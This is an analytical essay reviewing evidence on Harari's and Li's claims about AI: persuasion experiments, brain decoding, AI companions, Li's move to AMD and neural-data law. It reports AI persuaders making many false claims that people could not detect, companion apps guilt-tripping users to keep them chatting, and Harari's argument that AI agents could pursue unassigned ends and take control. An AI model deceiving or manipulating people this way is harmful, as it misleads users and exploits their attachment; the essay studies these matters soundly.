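- They trained models on conversations together with the participants' opinions and nine demographic and political facts about each of them.
- They trained a second model to pick, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that particular person.

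None of the methods added more than one point.

Models were more persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, with an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions. Many of the claims were false. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of the claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise.

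### Why the two studies differ

The results disagree less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each type of opponent, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the British experiment. Their famous figure also compares GPT-4 with people, a comparison the British experiment did not include.

Message length may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right arguments for the listener helps a lot when there is room for only two or three, but a persuader that can make twenty will probably include the right ones anyway. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary arguments, and suspected that it had chosen different issues to raise. That fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it by varying both message length and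 personal data in one experiment.

Other work mostly supports the smaller estimate. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people a story about a flood-prone city and an assistant that argued against the experts' budget. The assistant became less persuasive when it explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. It clumsily announced that it was using their background, so the result is weak evidence about subtle tailoring. The paper also describes political experiments by Lin and colleagues. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in the first three, but its advantage was no longer significant in the fourth, which added a group that received no personalised answers.

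*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that Matz and colleagues' messages did more to raise what people would pay or donate when they were matched to people's psychological profiles. Age and party are limited information about a person, and Salvi and colleagues expect personality or moral outlook to work better. None of these experimenters gave a model years of someone's private messages, which is closer to what Harari has in mind. Most of their models are also old by now, and a stronger model might make better use of the same facts.

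A conversation also personalises the argument, because the model can respond to the person's objections. In the British experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 52%. The difference may come partly from answering the individual and partly from fitting more claims into a conversation. If answering the individual matters most, a system can pick up the relevant information as the person talks, and a file prepared in advance adds little.

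### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026 AI could persuade people in written conversation better than skilled humans could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

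The advantage came largely from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI was only as persuasive as debaters the researchers had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

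This suggests that people are easier to persuade than some had hoped, but it does not match Harari's account of how hacking works. The models were more persuasive because they had more to say. A fast talker with a good memory has the same advantage over a slow one, without understanding the listener any better.

### How long it lasts, and whether people act on it

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The lasting effect of one conversation is therefore small, but two points could still decide a close election if a campaign could get enough voters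 to complete a fourteen-minute political chat without being paid.

The effects of repeated conversations might accumulate, but these trials did not test that. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied repetition in a different setting by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a model every day for five days. Some versions of the model could use earlier conversations or the answers to a long questionnaire, and others had no such information. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation changed how people sought advice and what they disclosed, so it may help a company gather data even where it adds little to persuasion.

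Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing was close to zero. Telling the model to give information about the issue worked well on opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised.

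This weakens the case against Harari as well as the case for him. The best estimate of what personal data adds, 0.43 points, is for opinions. If actions respond to different things, that estimate may not apply to them, and knowing who already sympathises would help anyone collecting signatures. Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for deciding what to say, but the experiments assigned people to conversations at random, so they could not measure the benefit of choosing.

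Even in the petition studies, the choice of strategy mattered little. The weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, and the strongest, which combined all the others, raised it by 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to persuasion is probably getting people to engage at all.

### Decoding speech from the brain

Neither the persuasion trials above nor the predictions from Likes and photographs used brain recordings, so the equation from Davos does not hold when read literally. The strong form of hacking would need much more. The closest thing to it is brain decoding, which infers what someone perceives, hears or intends to say from recordings of brain activity.

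The best results come from electrodes surgically implanted inside the skull. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (2025) reports that these have let people communicate at about 78 words a minute. These people were trying to speak aloud, so the decoder was conveying words they wanted others to hear. Imagined speech is harder to decode. The system has to learn to read the user's signals, and the user has to learn to control the system, which requires real-time feedback.

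Researchers have since decoded inner speech too. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, also from 2025, they recorded from the motor cortex, which controls movement, in four participants and decoded sentences as the participants imagined saying them. While participants counted or recalled a sequence, the decoder also picked up some aspects of what they were silently saying to themselves without being asked to.

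This is the closest any of these experiments comes to what Harari fears, but the participants had electrodes in their brains and were doing set tasks. The researchers also found that inner speech and attempted speech differ measurably, and they demonstrated methods that stop a device from decoding private speech by accident. An operator who wanted to listen could leave these methods out.

Results are far weaker without surgery. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* describes a study that used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants imagined one of five phrases, such as "I need help", and the program identified the phrase considerably more often than the one time in five expected by chance. The program only had to choose from a list of phrases the researchers had supplied. Magnetoencephalography equipment is expensive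 and cumbersome, but researchers have also had some success with caps of electrodes on the scalp, which are cheaper and easier to use.

The need for cooperation is another obstacle. To train a decoder, researchers need many recordings in which they know what the person was saying or imagining, and participants can spoil these recordings by thinking about something else. A government could force people to wear a device, but making them imagine the right sentence would be harder.

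The brain devices already on sale measure much less. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, an ethics paper from October 2026, reports that they give a rough indication of how tired or focused someone is. A regime that put one on every citizen could perhaps learn who was tired during the leader's speech. The methods that work best today for reading inner speech require surgery, so the regime would have to operate on each citizen first. Reading what people type would be easier and would also reveal a great deal.

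## Evidence from AI in use and from the speakers' later records

At Stanford, Harari said the danger came from combining AI with brain science. In interviews from 2026, he describes AI as an agent that makes its own decisions and language as its means of gaining control. Over the same years, Li argued for public research, and in November 2026 she became chief scientist of a chipmaker.

### Harari turns from biology to language

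In July 2026 Harari told El País (*Yuval Noah Harari: 'AI could be a great manipulative psychopath'*, 2026) that a tool stays under its user's control, while an agent makes decisions. A knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, he said, but an AI weapon mounted on a drone could decide which of two buildings to hit. He added that AI also invents, so it might devise a weapon nobody had thought of. As a precedent he cited AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which he said beat the world champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play.

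These examples prove less than he wants. AlphaGo found new moves, but people had fixed the rules and told it to win. Someone launched the drone and gave it a mission. In both cases the machine chooses only the means. To take power from humanity, a machine would have to pursue ends that nobody gave it, or pursue its assigned ends in ways nobody could stop. The distinction is less clear when the orders are vague, since a drone told to weaken the enemy makes choices that a general used to make.

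Harari went further on 5 October 2026 in a conversation with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, at Union Chapel in London. "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI," he said in an edited extract published by The Nerve as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He argued that humans conquered the world with language and that something else can now understand and generate it better than they can. He said AI can take over a religion, for example, if its believers think that a text ultimately controls everything. In his view, anyone who wants to keep some freedom must ask, "what am I beyond the words?"

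Harari keeps much of his 2019 argument here. He still argues that people lose authority to something that does a job better than they do, and that self-knowledge is the defence. He also still expects AI to do good in medicine. But his argument now relies on language where it used to rely on brain science, and it puts less emphasis on human hackers. In 2019 his worst case was a regime that watched everyone all the time. The London headline quotes him as saying that fascism isn't the worst case, because "Fascism is still human".

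Dropping biology strengthens Harari's argument. Words alone changed people's opinions in the persuasion experiments, so he no longer needs the Davos equation. But these experiments don't support the other half of his new case, because researchers told the models what to argue for.

Harari's case for losing control is brief. "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one," he told Ressa, and he pointed out that chickens don't control humans. Some less intelligent entities do control more intelligent ones, though. A parasite called *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats less afraid of the smell of cats, which helps it reach the cat's gut, where it reproduces. Babies get adults out of bed at night. These examples refute his universal claim, but they don't make anyone much safer, because both kinds of control evolved over a very long time and engineers have no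 such head start with AI.

The claim about words also overlooks that people would have to grant AI authority. Even if a program knows scripture better than any bishop, a congregation decides whose reading counts. Some people may grant AI that authority, but Harari's own position requires that they could also refuse, since he told the audience that humans are "still in control" and could stay so by making the right decisions.

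Harari wants governments and companies to use existing AI in medicine and transport and to give up the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This proposal is aimed at the danger he describes now and would do little about the one he described in 2019, because the models that out-argued champion debaters already exist. His earlier remedy, an assistant loyal to its user, doesn't fit the new danger very well either. It treated AI as a tool that could serve the user or a company, but an agent with aims of its own might serve neither.

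### Li moves from the university to a chipmaker

A week before the London event, Li had written, "The universe isn't made up of words, it's made of real things," to explain why World Labs, the startup she co-founded in 2024, builds world models (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*). Engineers train these models on video and similar data so that software can work out how objects behave in three dimensions, such as how a ball bounces.

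According to ifeng's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), the company's model Atlas can reconstruct a scene from many photographs or a few, or generate one from a written description alone. Li also showed work in which robots trained entirely in simulation and then operated in the real world. When Harari speaks of what lies beyond words, he probably means inner experience. A robot's ability to find its way around a kitchen has no bearing on that, but it does mean that AI will not be limited to what language can cover.

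Her remark accompanied the sale of World Labs to AMD, which makes chips for training and running AI. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $8.2 billion in stock, and announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase, as EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported. Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to the chief executive, Lisa Su. AMD had already invested in World Labs in two funding rounds, according to its *Investing in World Labs*.

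The sale is in tension with Li's earlier statements about research. In 2019 she thought universities were better placed than companies to attend to ordinary citizens' needs. In June 2026, in Scientific American's *Fei-Fei Li* (2026), she warned that computing power, data and talent were "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors". She welcomed the resulting technology but called the trend "not sustainable in the long term", because basic science trains people and lays the ground for later inventions. Three months later she agreed to take her own team into AMD. According to Caixin's *AMD以82亿美元收购World Labs 李飞飞任执行副总裁兼首席科学家* (2026), her reason was that AMD offered resources and engineering capacity that would speed up the research.

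At a robot-learning conference in Austin in November, shortly before the deal closed, Li was still calling the failure to give the public sector enough resources one of the biggest mistakes of this moment in history, according to the Chinese transcript in Leiphone's *李飞飞对话苏姿丰*. She wants universities and non-profits to test AI models and explain the good and the bad in them to the public and to governments, which is close to the independent evaluation she has compared with drug trials. Su agreed completely and said that reserving some of AMD's computing power for universities and long-term research was part of the company's job, but she gave no amount or date. Su also joked that the moderator should put the question to AMD's chief scientist, and Li can now fairly be asked it. AMD also has an interest in the matter, since it sells the chips that public laboratories would need.

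Stanford HAI worked on the same shortage. In 2020 Li and Etchemendy campaigned for a national research cloud that would give academics computing power and data, and in January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of such a scheme, the National AI Research Resource. The 2025 edition of the institute's annual survey, the *AI Index*, found that industry had produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. *Silicon Valley is pricing academics out of AI research* (2024), a Washington Post article, reported that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 specialised chips for all its work, while Meta aimed to acquire 350,000. HAI helped to put the problem on the government's agenda, but it could not keep the most advanced work on campus, which Li had said was necessary for AI to serve the public.

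### What Li now says about war, jobs and public distrust

Li's position on military AI has shifted too. During the row over Project Maven in 2018, she said it was "deeply against my principles" to work on anything she thought would weaponise AI. In a podcast released on 1 December 2026, she told the biographer Walter Isaacson that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that any tool would stay out of military use. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, quotes both remarks and calls the second a shift. Strictly speaking, they are compatible, because the first is about what Li herself would work on and the second is about what armies will do. But Isaacson also asked whether military use of the technology was more dangerous than technologists refusing to help with national security, or less, and she declined to choose.

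Li listed things that people had taken to war, including stones, knives, fire, gunpowder and aeroplanes. At Stanford she had used fire to suggest that societies learn to live with dangerous inventions. She now predicts from the comparison that armies will use AI, which is closer to Harari's reading of history than to her own in 2019. Gioino adds that Google, Li's former employer, removed a pledge to avoid weapons applications from its AI principles in 2025. Li has said that professional norms help to bind the people who develop AI, but this one lasted about seven years.

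She has been more consistent about work. In a conversation recorded before the AMD deal and published in Chinese translation in ifeng's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she said that hearing people attach the word "replace" to AI made her uncomfortable. She would rather they thought of AI as enhancing people, which she said was at least what she hoped it would do. Her hope matches the second goal of human-centred AI, but it is not a forecast, since employers can cut jobs using a tool that its designer meant as an aid. In the Scientific American interview she said that AI had "completely disrupted" software engineering and would do the same in other parts of research.

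Li worries that distrust will hold the technology back. In August she argued that the United States had to set an example of optimism about AI and that everyone would be worse off if it failed to, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026). She partly blamed scientists, herself included, for communicating badly. Poor communication may be part of the problem, but the same article mentions towns that object to data centres because of the water and energy they use, which better communication would not reduce. Li has also tried to separate confidence in people from confidence in machines, and is quoted doing so in the headline of an interview by Zhao (2025), *"I believe in humanity, not AI," Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder*.

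### Was AI very far off?

Li's "very, very, very far from that" was about machines becoming conscious or having feelings, so it should not be read as a failed prediction. Her view on this has barely changed. In the conversation that ifeng published, she said she had seen no clear evidence that any machine-learning model had human-like awareness. Models learn patterns from data and use them to make predictions, and she thinks mathematics explains the results. She added that awareness in humans and animals is tied to having a body, which an algorithm lacks.

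The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds. A complete mathematical account of a person's brain might also explain everything that person did, and nobody would conclude from it that the person felt nothing. The argument about bodies rests on a real difference between people and language models, although philosophers disagree about whether consciousness needs a body. Nobody can yet say whether her 2019 judgement was right.

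Her other remark, that the technology was "still very nascent", was about its ability and is now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

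Li admits that the field moved faster than she expected. In the ifeng conversation, she said she had thought algorithms that understood what was happening in a picture were many more years away. In Austin she called recent results from the leading laboratories breathtaking, though she did not think anyone had solved robotics. She may still have been right about the systems of 2019, but the immaturity of AI no longer works as a general answer to Harari. However, METR mostly measures skill at software, and a model that can do three days of a programmer's work may still be wrong about what its user fears.

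### Love and AI companions

Li also replied to Harari by asking whether love was hackable. Millions of people have since talked to companion chatbots, programs that play the part of a friend or partner, and some have become deeply attached to them. Such attachment does not require advanced technology. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, and was disturbed by how quickly they confided in it.

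Heavy chatbot use often goes with loneliness, but it is hard to tell which causes which. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made some of them lonely, or lonely people may have talked to it more.

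Even a strong attachment does not prove manipulation. People can love dogs, dead poets and characters in novels without anyone having tricked them. Proving manipulation requires evidence that a company created or used the attachment in a way that bypassed the person's own reasons. De Freitas and colleagues come close to providing it in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of the farewells they collected, the app tried to hold the user back, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In their experiments, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

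This is fairly good evidence that manipulation occurs and that it requires little knowledge of the person. An app can make anybody feel guilty about leaving, even if it has no profile of their fears and hopes. The five-day study of relationship advice supported the same conclusion.

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, raise the same question about far more serious harm. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed a product that made children dependent and had failed to protect them. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Her case is strong evidence of how attached a child can become to a chatbot, but because of the settlement, no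 jury decided whether the product's design caused her son's death.

### Loyal assistants and protection for brain data

Harari and Li both wanted assistants that would serve the user, not the company. Before 2019, Yale law professor Jack Balkin had proposed a legal model for this, treating companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries" with duties to their users like those a doctor has to a patient. Senator Brian Schatz put duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality into the Data Care Act, which he introduced in 2018 and reintroduced in 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass it. A serious difficulty, which Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), is that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users hand over more data and attention.

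Siri and Alexa, the two assistants Harari named at Stanford, have not moved far in the direction he wanted. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of some Alexa speakers keep their voice recordings off its servers. The same year, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a claim that Siri had recorded private conversations, though it denied wrongdoing. Both companies must obey consumer and privacy law, but those obligations are much weaker than a lawyer's duty to put the client first. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm, but a company can comply and still recommend whatever earns it the most.

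Lawmakers have moved faster on brain data, even though the devices on sale can read very little. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete recordings it held from former senator Guido Girardi's headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

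The American laws have gaps where, by Harari's argument, people most need protection. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, to identify someone, so a headset maker that only wants to know when its customers are bored may not be covered. California's privacy act regulates businesses, so it doesn't cover the government in Harari's second dystopia. Its definition of neural data also excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so a mood inferred from what a customer types gets only the general privacy protections, even though the same mood read from a headset would get the special ones.
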